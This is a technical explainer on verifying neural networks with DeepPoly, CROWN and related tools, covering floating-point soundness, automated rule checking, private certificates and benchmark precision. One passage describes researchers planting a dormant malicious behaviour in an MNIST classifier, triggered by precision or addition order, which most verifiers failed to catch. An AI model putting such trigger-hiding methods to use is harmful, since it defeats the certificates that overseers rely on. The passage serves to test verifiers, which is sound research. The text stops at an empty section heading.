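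Functions of two inputs are bounded by planes instead of lines. The LSTM, a network that processes sequences such as speech, multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh, and there is no closed formula for the best planes around $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* samples points from the input rectangle and uses a linear program to fit the highest plane that lies below the function at all of them. This plane may still rise above the function between the samples, so the method finds the largest excess over the whole rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount. For the upper bound, it fits the lowest plane above the samples and raises it by the largest shortfall.

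## Does the proof cover the program that actually runs?

The soundness proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers run both DeepPoly and the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. DeepPoly has extra rules that stop its own rounding errors from making a bound false. These rules don't cover every way of running a network, and researchers have built networks that pass verification and then give wrong answers when they run. DeepPoly's rules or code may also contain mistakes, and newer tools can check for some of these automatically.

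### How rounding makes a bound false

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of digits, about 7 decimal digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision, so values that need more digits are rounded. Most networks have coefficients that need rounding. The 12-variable example doesn't, because all its coefficients are short sums of powers of two, which binary arithmetic represents exactly.

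Suppose a computer rounds each result to the nearest number with three significant decimal digits. Take one input $x \in [-1, 0.8]$, a ReLU $y = \max(0,x)$ and the margin $0.8 - y$. The margin is 0 at $x = 0.8$, where the two classes tie, so it is not positive everywhere.

DeepPoly's upper line for this ReLU has slope $0.8/1.8 = 4/9$ and the same intercept. Rounding gives $0.444\,x + 0.444$, which equals 0.7992 at $x = 0.8$. The ReLU outputs 0.8 there, so the rounded line is no longer an upper bound. Back-substitution with this line gives

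$$0.8 - y \;\ge\; 0.356 - 0.444\,x \;\ge\; 0.356 - 0.355 = 0.001,$$

where the product $0.444 \cdot 0.8 = 0.3552$ has also been rounded. The computed lower bound is positive, so the analysis "proves" a false property.

Each error is far smaller in double precision, but a large network needs many millions of operations. A false proof also requires a true margin close to zero, since small errors can't turn a clearly negative margin into a positive one.

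### DeepPoly's outward rounding

Singh and colleagues replace each coefficient and constant by an interval that contains its exact value. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, following interval rules that Antoine Miné published in 2004. In three-digit arithmetic, $4/9$ becomes $[0.444, 0.445]$. A symbolic bound then has the form

$$[v^-, v^+] + \sum_j\, [w_j^-, w_j^+]\; x_j.$$

At each point, this expression evaluates to an interval. A lower symbolic bound uses the interval's lower end, and an upper symbolic bound uses its upper end. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly computes the slope and intercept of the upper line in interval arithmetic. The lower line doesn't require interval arithmetic because its slope is exactly 0 or 1.

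Back-substitution normally picks a symbolic bound by the sign of the coefficient. With interval coefficients, the rule for a lower bound has three cases:

- If $w_j^- \ge 0$, the coefficient cannot be negative, and DeepPoly substitutes the symbolic lower bound of $x_j$.
- If $w_j^+ \le 0$, the coefficient cannot be positive, and DeepPoly substitutes the symbolic upper bound.
- If the interval has 0 in its interior, the sign is unknown. DeepPoly replaces the whole term by the smallest product of a number in $[w_j^-, w_j^+]$ and a number in $[l_j, u_j]$, again with outward rounding.

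In the example, $y$ has coefficient $-1$, so DeepPoly substitutes its upper line. The margin's lower expression becomes

$$[0.355, 0.356] + [-0.445, -0.444]\; x.$$

The coefficient of $x$ is negative, so DeepPoly inserts the upper end, $x = 0.8$. The product is $[-0.356, -0.355]$ and the sum is $[-0.001, 0.001]$. DeepPoly takes the lower end, $-0.001$, and correctly fails to prove the property.

The third case arises when two contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a later neuron computes $0.889\,x - 2y$. After the upper line replaces $y$, the coefficient of $x$ is

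$$0.889 - 2 \cdot [0.444, 0.445] = [-0.001, 0.001].$$

The exact coefficient is $0.889 - 8/9$, or about 0.0001, but its sign can't be determined from the rounded numbers. Choosing the symbolic bound for the wrong sign could make the result false. With the stored interval $[-1, 0.8]$, the smallest product is $-0.001$, which is a valid bound whether the coefficient is positive or negative.

This step ends back-substitution for the variable, so later terms cannot cancel against it. The loss should usually be small, because rounding alone can make a coefficient's sign uncertain only when the coefficient is close to zero. The step also relies on the domain invariant, since it uses the stored interval of $x_j$.

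Sigmoid and tanh need a further precaution on narrow input intervals. The slope of the chord is a small difference between two similar numbers, divided by another small number, so rounding can change it greatly. For the sigmoid on $[-1.01, -1]$, three-digit arithmetic gives

$$\frac{[0.268, 0.269] - [0.266, 0.267]}{0.01} = [0.1, 0.3],$$

although the true slope is about 0.196. If an upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is not steep enough, it crosses the curve before the right end and stops being an upper bound. Singh and colleagues report that such crossings are frequent for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects them and falls back on constant bounds, here the box $[0.266, 0.269]$. The output loses its symbolic link to the input, but its interval is narrow anyway.

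The 2019 paper states these floating-point rules without a proof like the ones it gives for real arithmetic.

### Which tools have this protection

Singh and colleagues describe DeepZ as sound for floating-point arithmetic and two other verifiers of the time, Fast-Lin and Reluplex, as unsound. They add that adapting Fast-Lin would not be trivial.

Sources differ on whether CROWN accounts for floating-point error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) wrote that most certification algorithms had not considered this error, and cited only DeepZ and DeepPoly as exceptions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) count CROWN among the methods that handle floating-point computation and correctly bound the exact network.

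Singh and colleagues prove in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* that Scepter, a recent DeepPoly implementation, computes the same bounds "in exact arithmetic" as the general interpreter it specialises. This theorem rules out errors from the specialisation, but not from rounding.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Jia and Rinard tested whether rounding errors matter for networks that nobody has tampered with. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial optimisation solver. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial examples. They then ran each network on 32 images with each of five convolution implementations from the PyTorch library, for a total of 320 cases.

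In 82 of them, they found a pair of images that contradicted MIPVerify. The first was a darkened version of the original image, for which MIPVerify reported that no adversarial example existed. The second was an adversarial example within the permitted distance. The results varied with the implementation:

| Convolution method | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
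| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm saves multiplications but has larger rounding errors, and it produced the most failures.

These failures occur where the true margin is barely positive. A complete verifier can certify such images because it computes the margin almost exactly, while an incomplete one usually can't because its bounds are too loose. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the 32 darkened ones, so its loose bounds prevented these failures here.

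That protection disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built one that CROWN certified, then found adversarial inputs for all five implementations. This experiment compares CROWN's answer with the running network's output, so it doesn't show whether CROWN's bounds were also wrong for the exact network.

Jia and Rinard argue that a safety reserve, such as verifying $\epsilon = 0.1$ and claiming only 0.09999, does not give a guarantee, because the error can be much larger in some networks and an attacker can scale the scores at will. They consider DeepPoly's approach more feasible than exact arithmetic, but note that it assumes the network computes each weighted sum directly. Winograd convolution or a lower-precision number format would invalidate the guarantee or require changes to the analysis. They therefore ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations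 their results cover.

### The order of additions

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness, which earlier work often treated as one property. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Outward rounding is designed for theoretical soundness and does not ensure practical soundness.

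The main obstacle is that the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In three-digit arithmetic, adding 4, 4, 2, 1000 and $-1000$ from left to right gives partial sums of 8, 10, 1010 and 10. No step needs rounding, so an interval analysis in this order returns exactly $[10, 10]$. If the computer instead starts with 1000 and adds $-1000$ last, it rounds 1004 back to 1000, loses the other 4 and the 2 in the same way, and returns 0. The interval contains the exact sum but not this output.

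Szász and colleagues prove that the interval computed for a sum contains the deployed program's output if the analysis and the program use the same order, precision and rounding. They also prove that if the program may add the terms in any order, the interval can miss a possible output for some inputs and some order of analysis. For a plain sum of constants, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval evaluation, so the result applies to them too. Szász and colleagues prove a similar result for zonotope methods, even though these widen their intervals slightly to allow for rounding.

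The order is often hard to know because it depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. Parallel hardware can also change it from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest output is NP-hard.

To test existing tools, researchers hid a malicious behaviour in an MNIST classifier. An attacker could set the behaviour to appear only when the computation used a certain precision or added numbers in a certain order. The classifier gets 98.11% of test images right when the behaviour is dormant and 0.11% when it is active. One version scored 98.11% on a GPU when it processed images in batches of ten, and 0.11% on the same GPU when it processed them one at a time.

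A practically sound verifier should certify none of these networks. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, DeepPoly among them, on the first 100 MNIST test images:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |

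The researchers attribute DeepPoly's success on the harder order test to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of addition may have included the malicious output. In the hardest test, the malicious behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments they tried. They still count a missed detection as a failure because a user can rarely rule out every other environment.

Because all of these networks were sabotaged, the experiment shows that a certificate doesn't protect against a malicious supplier, but it doesn't measure how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier. They expect one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because the problem would otherwise take too much computation. A deterministic environment would help greatly, but the verifier would then have to follow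 its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits.

### Checking the rules automatically

Apart from rounding, a verifier can be wrong because of a mistake in its mathematics. Developers often change DeepPoly's rules to save time or memory, and the original pen-and-paper proof may not cover the new version. ProveSound, the proof checker from *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, can verify the changed rules automatically.

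The user first writes the rules in ConstraintFlow. DeepPoly takes 20 lines of code in a version that uses 0 as the symbolic lower bound of every unstable ReLU. The first line declares that the analysis stores $l$, $u$ and two symbolic bounds for each neuron, and that the neuron's value must satisfy all four. Seven lines define back-substitution, eleven give the affine and ReLU rules, and the last sets the order in which the analysis visits the neurons.

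A rule must be sound for every network, and there are infinitely many. ProveSound handles this with a symbolic network, which contains only the neurons that the rule uses. Their values, bounds and weights are unknowns, and ProveSound assumes nothing about the rest of the architecture. For a ReLU, two neurons are enough, the input $x$ and the output $y$. In the unstable case, the rule is sound if

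$$
\begin{aligned}
&l \le x \le u,\quad l < 0 < u,\quad y = \max(0,x)\\
&\qquad\Longrightarrow\quad 0 \le y \le u \ \text{ and }\ y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.
\end{aligned}
$$

ProveSound sends this statement to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution). Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the first line and violate the second. If there are none, the rule is sound for every unstable ReLU in every network. If the upper bound were missing its constant term, Z3 could return the counterexample $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $x = 1$, where the faulty bound gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 1.

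Some rules use the individual terms of a stored symbolic bound, for example to substitute it one layer further back. For these rules, ProveSound writes the bound as $c_0 + c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + \dots$ with unknown coefficients, adds the neurons $n_1, n_2, \dots$ to the symbolic network, and assumes that the stored bounds of these neurons are valid.

Back-substitution is harder because it is a loop, and the number of rounds depends on the network. The user has to supply the loop invariant described earlier, $e \le n$ for a lower bound. Once Z3 has confirmed the invariant, ProveSound represents the loop's result by an arbitrary linear expression and assumes only that the invariant holds for it. If the invariant is too weak, ProveSound may fail to verify a sound rule, but it won't accept an unsound one.

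### What ProveSound has verified

The evaluation covers DeepPoly, interval propagation, DeepZ and three other analyses. RefineZono adds solver calls to zonotopes, Vegas combines a forward and a backward analysis, and Hybrid Zonotope mixes zonotopes with intervals. These are the times Z3 needed to verify correct rules:

| Analysis | ReLU | Affine | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 1.5 s | 890 s | 197 s |
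| Interval propagation | 0.5 s | 541 s | 4 s |
| DeepZ | 0.5 s | 855 s | 365 s |
| RefineZono | 1.0 s | 330 s | 376 s |
| Vegas (backward part) | 0.6 s | 25 s | – |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 s | – | 11 s |

DeepPoly's affine rule takes the longest to verify because Z3 must also check the loop invariant. One check covers all later uses of a rule, so fifteen minutes is reasonable.

ProveSound also verified the DeepPoly variants BALANCE Cert, REUSE Cert and SymPoly. Because SymPoly leaves $\lambda$ unspecified, a single check covers every possible slope.

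To test error detection, the researchers used a program to insert random bugs into the rules. For DeepPoly, ProveSound found the bug in the ReLU rule in 0.07 seconds, the one in the affine rule in about 10 seconds, and the one in the max-pooling rule in 23 minutes. Because the bugs were planted, the test does not measure how many errors published verifiers contain.

The guarantee holds for any number of layers, but it has limits on size. The affine check in the table allows up to 2,048 neurons in the previous layer and the same number of terms in a symbolic bound, while the pooling checks allow up to 10. The researchers also ran the affine check for sizes up to 8,192, or more than 64 million weights in one layer.

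ProveSound does not cover sigmoid and tanh, so it could not catch the faulty sigmoid derivative described earlier.

Z3 also works with real numbers, so the proofs don't account for rounding. ProveSound checks the ConstraintFlow specification, not the code of tools such as ERAN, ELINA or auto_LiRPA, so a programming error in one of these libraries can make its bounds false even if the rules are correct. The researchers judged ordinary program verifiers unsuitable for these libraries, which are large and written in general-purpose languages.

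Generating the analyser from the specification narrows the gap between the proof and the program that runs. An earlier tool, Neuton, translates ConstraintFlow specifications into tensor programs, which Scepter takes as input. A user can therefore verify the rules with ProveSound and run code derived from the same text. The user must still trust the translation software, the GPU libraries and floating-point arithmetic.

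### Proof assistants

Verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network, and the export can change details such as padding at image edges. A certificate that is correct for the copy may then not apply to the original. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the network once in Lean 4, then runs, differentiates and analyses that same definition. Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against a small set of logical rules.

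TorchLean can interpret a network over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, intervals or linear bounds. It computes interval and CROWN-style bounds itself, and it can check an outside verifier's certificates against the network's definition in Lean, so the user doesn't have to trust that verifier. George and colleagues do not treat TorchLean's GPU routines as verified code. The theorem they highlight for its network graphs is about differentiation, while for bounds they list an implementation and a certificate checker.

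They also point to Brucker and Stell (2023), who import trained networks into Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, and prove safety properties of them. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) applies the idea of a separate, verified checker in another system, Imandra.

### Certificates for secret networks

Checking a certificate normally requires the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that applies such proofs to CROWN's bounds. The network's owner runs CROWN on a version of the network with rounded integer weights, commits cryptographically to the weights and all intermediate results, and proves that each step was correct.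 A line bounds a sigmoid on a whole interval if it does so at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

For a ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took just under four minutes and checking it took about ten seconds. These times are for variants of the cryptographic protocols without the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues expect that adding it would increase the times by only a small constant factor. The proof covers the integer version of the network, not the floating-point one. In the tests, PANDA certified everything that CROWN had certified, but nothing guarantees that the integer and floating-point networks agree. Azkaban, a similar system from 2026 based on DeepZ's zonotopes, includes the error from rounding to integers in its analysis.

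Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, also keep the input secret. In their system, SecureCROWN, the owner of the network and the owner of the data compute the bounds together and learn only the final result. The computation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds. The privacy guarantee assumes that both owners follow the protocol. Zhong and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check the computation afterwards.

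## How much precision does back-substitution buy in measured tests?

On a set of 32 image classifiers, DeepPoly reached a mean precision of 74%, compared with 23% for interval propagation. ReuseCert, the DeepPoly variant that reuses cached expressions from earlier backward passes, reached 53%. These figures come from Singh, Sarita and colleagues' 2025 paper on the Neuton compiler, *A Tensor-Based Compiler and a Runtime for Neuron-Level DNN Certifier Specifications*, which they revised in October 2026 and retitled *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*. Neuton generates every certifier from a short specification and runs them all on the same networks, so differences in precision reflect the rules of each analysis more than how well it was programmed.

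### Eight certifiers on 32 networks

The networks come from the benchmark suite of ERAN, an older verification tool that includes DeepPoly. Eighteen classify MNIST digits and fourteen classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Seventeen of them had ordinary training. Eight had adversarial training, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find adversarial examples and trains the network to classify them correctly. The other seven had DiffAI training, which includes bounds from abstract interpretation in the training loss to make the networks easier to verify.

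The permitted pixel change $\epsilon$ differs between networks, from 0.004 to 0.2 on MNIST and from 0.00004 to about 0.004 on CIFAR-10. All seven CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training were tested at the smallest value, which is about a hundredth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A different choice of $\epsilon$ would shift every average, so the gaps between certifiers are more informative than the percentages.

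Singh and colleagues report precision as a percentage for each network but give no formula. It is presumably the share of test images, in a batch of 10 or 100, for which the certifier proves that the label stays constant. If so, a tighter bound increases precision only if it lifts a margin above zero.

The table combines the mean precisions with running times from a separate experiment, which used ten images at a time on four CPU cores. The times are geometric means over the networks that each certifier finished within 200 seconds.

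| Certifier | Mean precision | Time for ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 23% | 0.07 s |
| ZID | 51% | 0.59 s |
| ReuseCert | 53% | 1.57 s |
| DeepPoly | 74% | 2.75 s |
| SkipPoly | 74% | 2.44 s |
| PolyZono | 74% | 4.36 s |

DeepPoly proves 51 percentage points more of the properties than intervals do, but takes roughly 40 times as much computing time. The evaluation includes no attack that would show how many of the remaining 26% are false, so we can't tell how many of them a better verifier could prove.

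ReuseCert comes closest to isolating the effect of back-substitution. Its ReLU rule applies the slopes to the stored linear bounds of the ReLU's input, whereas DeepPoly applies them to the input neuron itself. Later passes therefore reuse expressions that earlier passes have already substituted back towards the inputs. This is very close to forward linear substitution, which can never be tighter than back-substitution when both use the same ReLU lines. The measured gap in precision between ReuseCert and DeepPoly is 21 percentage points. Roughly, having linear bounds at all raises precision from 23% to 53%, and merging coefficients before choosing between lower and upper bounds adds those 21 points.

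ReuseCert saves time less consistently. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks. On a large convolutional MNIST network, it took 6.7 seconds and DeepPoly took 34.5, but on one CIFAR-10 network, it took 4.8 seconds and DeepPoly took 3.0.

SkipPoly also shortens the backward pass, but without losing precision. It writes the bounds of a ReLU output in terms of neurons two layers back. In the 12-variable example, DeepPoly records $x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1$, while SkipPoly would record

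$$x_5 \le 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1.$$

Replacing $x_3$ early loses no precision, because $x_3$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. Its lower and upper bounds are the same, so the analysis doesn't have to choose between them. As expected, SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks.

SkipPoly was at least as fast as DeepPoly on only 16 of the networks. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, SkipPoly took 1.8 seconds and DeepPoly took 2.9. On ConvSuper, the largest of the convolutional MNIST networks, SkipPoly hit the 200-second limit, while DeepPoly finished in 70 seconds. This is plausibly because multiplying a convolution's weights by a separate slope for each ReLU means that all positions no longer share the same filter.

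PolyZono keeps a zonotope alongside DeepPoly's constraints and takes the tighter of the two intervals at each affine neuron. It took longer than DeepPoly on every network tested and did not change the precision on any of them.

ZID uses DeepZ for the early layers, intervals for the middle layers and back-substitution only for the last layer. It recovered more than half of DeepPoly's advantage over intervals and ran faster than DeepPoly on all 32 networks, but it was more precise than interval propagation on only 22 of them.

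### Stopping after p layers

In Neuton, changing one line of the specification sets how many layers a backward pass covers. Singh and colleagues used this to define DeepPoly$_p$, a family of analyses that substitute back through $p$ layers and then insert the stored intervals. Setting $p = 0$ inserts the previous layer's intervals immediately, as interval propagation does, and setting $p$ to the depth of the network gives ordinary DeepPoly.

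In the 12-variable example, $p = 1$ is already enough to prove the property.

Singh and colleagues describe how precision changed with $p$ on six representative networks, one for each combination of data set and training method. Precision generally kept rising on networks with ordinary training, but on PGD-trained networks it rose at first and then levelled off, so raising $p$ further only added running time.

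That contrast rests on two networks of each kind, and the results for all 32 weaken it. The depth at which precision levels off ranges from $p = 0$ to the whole network, so back-substitution added no precision on at least one network. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training method doesn't predict this depth. Plain intervals can even be more precise on some networks, because DeepPoly's lower ReLU lines may allow negative outputs. Where precision levelled off early, stopping back-substitution at that depth was up to 139 times faster with no loss of precision.

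The right depth for back-substitution isn't known in advance, so a fixed limit may be too low or too high. An analyser could instead back-substitute through a few layers first and go further only if the proof fails, much as BALANCE Cert does.

### The 2019 tests against DeepZ

In the original evaluation, Singh and colleagues tested whether DeepPoly could prove more than the best scalable verifiers of its day, not how much precision back-substitution adds. They took the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept those that the network being tested classified correctly. They measured verified robustness, the percentage of these images for which a verifier could prove that no permitted change alters the label. The networks had up to 88,500 hidden units.

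"An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks" compares DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on its smallest MNIST network, which has 610 hidden units in six layers, with each tool running on a single thread. DeepPoly was the most precise and the fastest. Fast-Lin and DeepZ proved exactly the same properties, though DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin. AI2 was much less precise and much slower than the others. The remaining comparisons involve only DeepPoly and DeepZ.

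These are the results that the paper quotes for fully connected networks:

| Network | Hidden units | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, 9 hidden layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, ReLU, 4 hidden layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 6 hidden layers | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
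| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 9 hidden layers | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 7 hidden layers | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

It would be a mistake to credit the gains on ReLU networks to back-substitution. Suppose DeepPoly used a lower line parallel to its upper line, with slope $u/(u-l)$, and let $t$ be the vertical gap between the two lines. If the ReLU's output ends up with total coefficient $w$ in a later expression, the gap contributes $\min(w,0)\,t$ to the lower bound. In DeepZ, the same ReLU contributes $wt/2$ plus a noise term that ranges over $\pm|w|t/2$, and the minimum is again

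$$\frac{wt}{2} - \frac{|w|\,t}{2} = \min(w,0)\,t.$$

If DeepPoly used the same lower line as DeepZ for each ReLU, the two methods would compute identical bounds for every weighted sum. DeepZ's zonotopes keep their noise symbols to the end, so contributions from the same neuron cancel, as they do when DeepPoly merges coefficients during back-substitution. On ReLU networks, the difference between the methods is therefore the lower line, which has slope 0 or 1 in DeepPoly and $u/(u-l)$ in DeepZ. Singh and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in two networks, and DeepPoly's lines left fewer in both.

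The sigmoid and tanh results look more dramatic partly because of the $\epsilon$ at which they were measured. On the sigmoid network, DeepZ's success rate starts to fall steeply at $\epsilon = 0.02$, and the quoted figures are from $\epsilon = 0.03$. DeepPoly's lines for these functions differ from DeepZ's only at neurons whose input stays on one side of 0, so the gain must start at those neurons. Tighter bounds there narrow the intervals of the next layer, which may keep more neurons on one side of 0.

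DeepPoly was also faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks, by a factor of up to 4 on the nine-layer MNIST network and up to 7 on the smallest CIFAR-10 network. DeepZ was faster on convolutional networks because its zonotope code made better use of the many zero weights.

### Networks where DeepZ kept up

All the large convolutional networks in the 2019 tests had DiffAI training. Here the two methods were much closer:

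| Network | Hidden units | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
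| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly took between 3 and 10 times as long as DeepZ and, at the smaller values of $\epsilon$, was little or no more precise. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ on the MNIST ConvBig network, DeepZ verified one percentage point more of the images than DeepPoly, a difference of about one image.

The same thing happened on ConvSmall, a smaller convolutional design. On the DiffAI-trained MNIST version, DeepZ's proof rate was slightly higher than DeepPoly's for $\epsilon$ up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it dropped to 53%, while DeepPoly's was still 70%. On the CIFAR-10 version, DeepZ was slightly ahead at $\epsilon = 0.008$ and behind at 0.012. These results, from Singh and colleagues' own tests, contradict their claim that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than its competitors on their benchmarks.

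Such reversals can happen because DeepZ's intermediate slope sometimes suits the later layers better than the line the area rule picks. They seem to be small and rare. The Neuton tests included seven DiffAI-trained networks, and PolyZono, which takes the tighter interval at each affine neuron, was no more precise than DeepPoly on any of them.

### A proof about rotations

One experiment in the 2019 paper combines rotation with independent changes to each pixel. Singh and colleagues used the smallest MNIST network and a single image of the digit 3. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001 and then rotated the result by any angle between $-45$ and 65 degrees. The rotation interpolates linearly between neighbouring pixels, so every angle in the range can produce a different image.

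To enclose the rotated images in boxes, the researchers ran interval analysis on the rotation code for a range of angles, which gives an interval for each pixel. They could also divide a range into smaller pieces, analyse each piece and draw one box around all the results. They made four attempts:

| Batches (one DeepPoly run each) | Pieces per batch | Time to compute boxes | DeepPoly time | Proved? |
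|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

Even the tightest single box fails, because a box that contains a 3 at every angle from $-45$ to 65 degrees also contains many images that are not a rotated 3. With 220 batches, each box covers only half a degree, but some pixel intervals were still too wide when interval analysis handled each batch in one go. Splitting each batch into 300 pieces for interval analysis, or 66,000 in all, made the boxes tight enough for DeepPoly to prove all 220 cases.

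All four attempts used the same network and DeepPoly rules. Only the boxes changed, so success here depended on how well they described the input region. Singh and colleagues considered this the first proof of its kind, but it covers one image on a network of 610 hidden units and took eight minutes.

### Scale in 2026

Newer implementations have made DeepPoly much faster without changing its rules. In the Neuton tests, ERAN finished DeepPoly within 200 seconds on only 17 of the 32 networks, and Neuton was on average 13 times faster on those 17. Neuton averaged 0.73 times the speed of the hand-written library auto_LiRPA.

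Scepter, which Singh and colleagues presented in November 2026, starts from Neuton's programs and works out in advance everything that depends only on the network's architecture, such as which coefficients can be nonzero. It then reuses the resulting program for different weights and input regions. On GPUs, it ran DeepPoly 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 22 times faster than another library, IVAN. Both figures are geometric means over the networks that Scepter and the other tool both completed.

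Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. Among the other DeepPoly implementations compared, the largest network completed was ResNet34, with about 968,000. A completed analysis produces valid bounds, but they may still be too loose to prove robustness. Scepter's bounds are the same as Neuton's apart from rounding, so its gain is in speed.

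The additional proofs that Singh and colleagues highlight come from other networks and from a procedure that splits the input region into smaller and smaller parts. They used DeepPoly to bound each part, once with Scepter and once with auto_LiRPA, with the same search settings and a limit of 25 seconds per problem. On the lsnc_relu benchmark, auto_LiRPA solved 12 of the 80 problems and ran out of time on the other 68. Scepter solved all 80 and proved the property in each of those 68. It processed a median of 6.3 million subregions per second across the benchmark.

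On a second benchmark, Cersyve, the extra speed mattered much less. Both versions found counterexamples to 18 of the 36 properties. Scepter proved 15 others, auto_LiRPA proved 14, and the rest timed out.

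## Is DeepPoly the same as CROWN, and what limits its precision?

On ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, DeepPoly and CROWN are the same algorithm except when an unstable ReLU's input interval is symmetric around 0. On sigmoid and tanh networks, they bound the activation function with different lines. Both can lose precision from a poorly chosen lower line, which better slopes can fix. Both also relax each ReLU separately, which loses precision that no choice of slopes can recover.

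### Two descriptions of one algorithm

CROWN appeared in November 2018, two months before DeepPoly. Zhang and colleagues never mention abstract domains. They start from an optimisation problem, replace each activation function by a linear lower and a linear upper bound, and prove that the network's outputs then lie between two linear functions of the input. This replacement is called a linear relaxation. Most of the vocabulary translates directly:

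| DeepPoly | CROWN |
|---|---|
| Symbolic bounds of an activation | Linear bounds on the activation function |
| Concrete bounds of a weighted sum | Pre-activation bounds |
| Back-substitution | Backward propagation of "equivalent" weights |
| Abstract element and its concretisation | No counterpart |
| Soundness and domain invariant | One theorem about the output bounds |

For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly and CROWN use the same upper line and choose the lower line that minimizes the area between the two. Both run a separate backward pass for every layer. Baader et al. and Balauca et al. each call DeepPoly "mathematically identical" to CROWN. Martin Vechev co-wrote both of those papers and the DeepPoly paper. Lyu et al. describe similar methods as special cases of CROWN or different views of it.

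The two papers address slightly different problems. DeepPoly tries to prove a property on a fixed input region. CROWN uses binary search to find the largest $\epsilon$ it can certify around an input, raising $\epsilon$ after a successful proof and lowering it after a failure. CROWN's main formula subtracts the upper bound of one score from the lower bound of another, which would give $-1$ on the running example. According to a footnote, merging the two scores into the last layer's weights improves the bound. This is the same as DeepPoly's extra margin neuron.

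CROWN's experiments also show how much the choice of lower line matters. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, is a special case of CROWN in which the lower line has the same slope as the upper one, as in DeepZ. Zhang and colleagues compared the certified $\epsilon$ of the two methods on 100 test images per network, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average was 0.0082 with Fast-Lin and 0.0100 with CROWN, an increase of 21%. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the increase was 26%. CROWN took roughly twice as long, plausibly because Fast-Lin uses one set of coefficients for both the lower and upper bounds, while CROWN uses a separate set for each.

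### Where the methods differ

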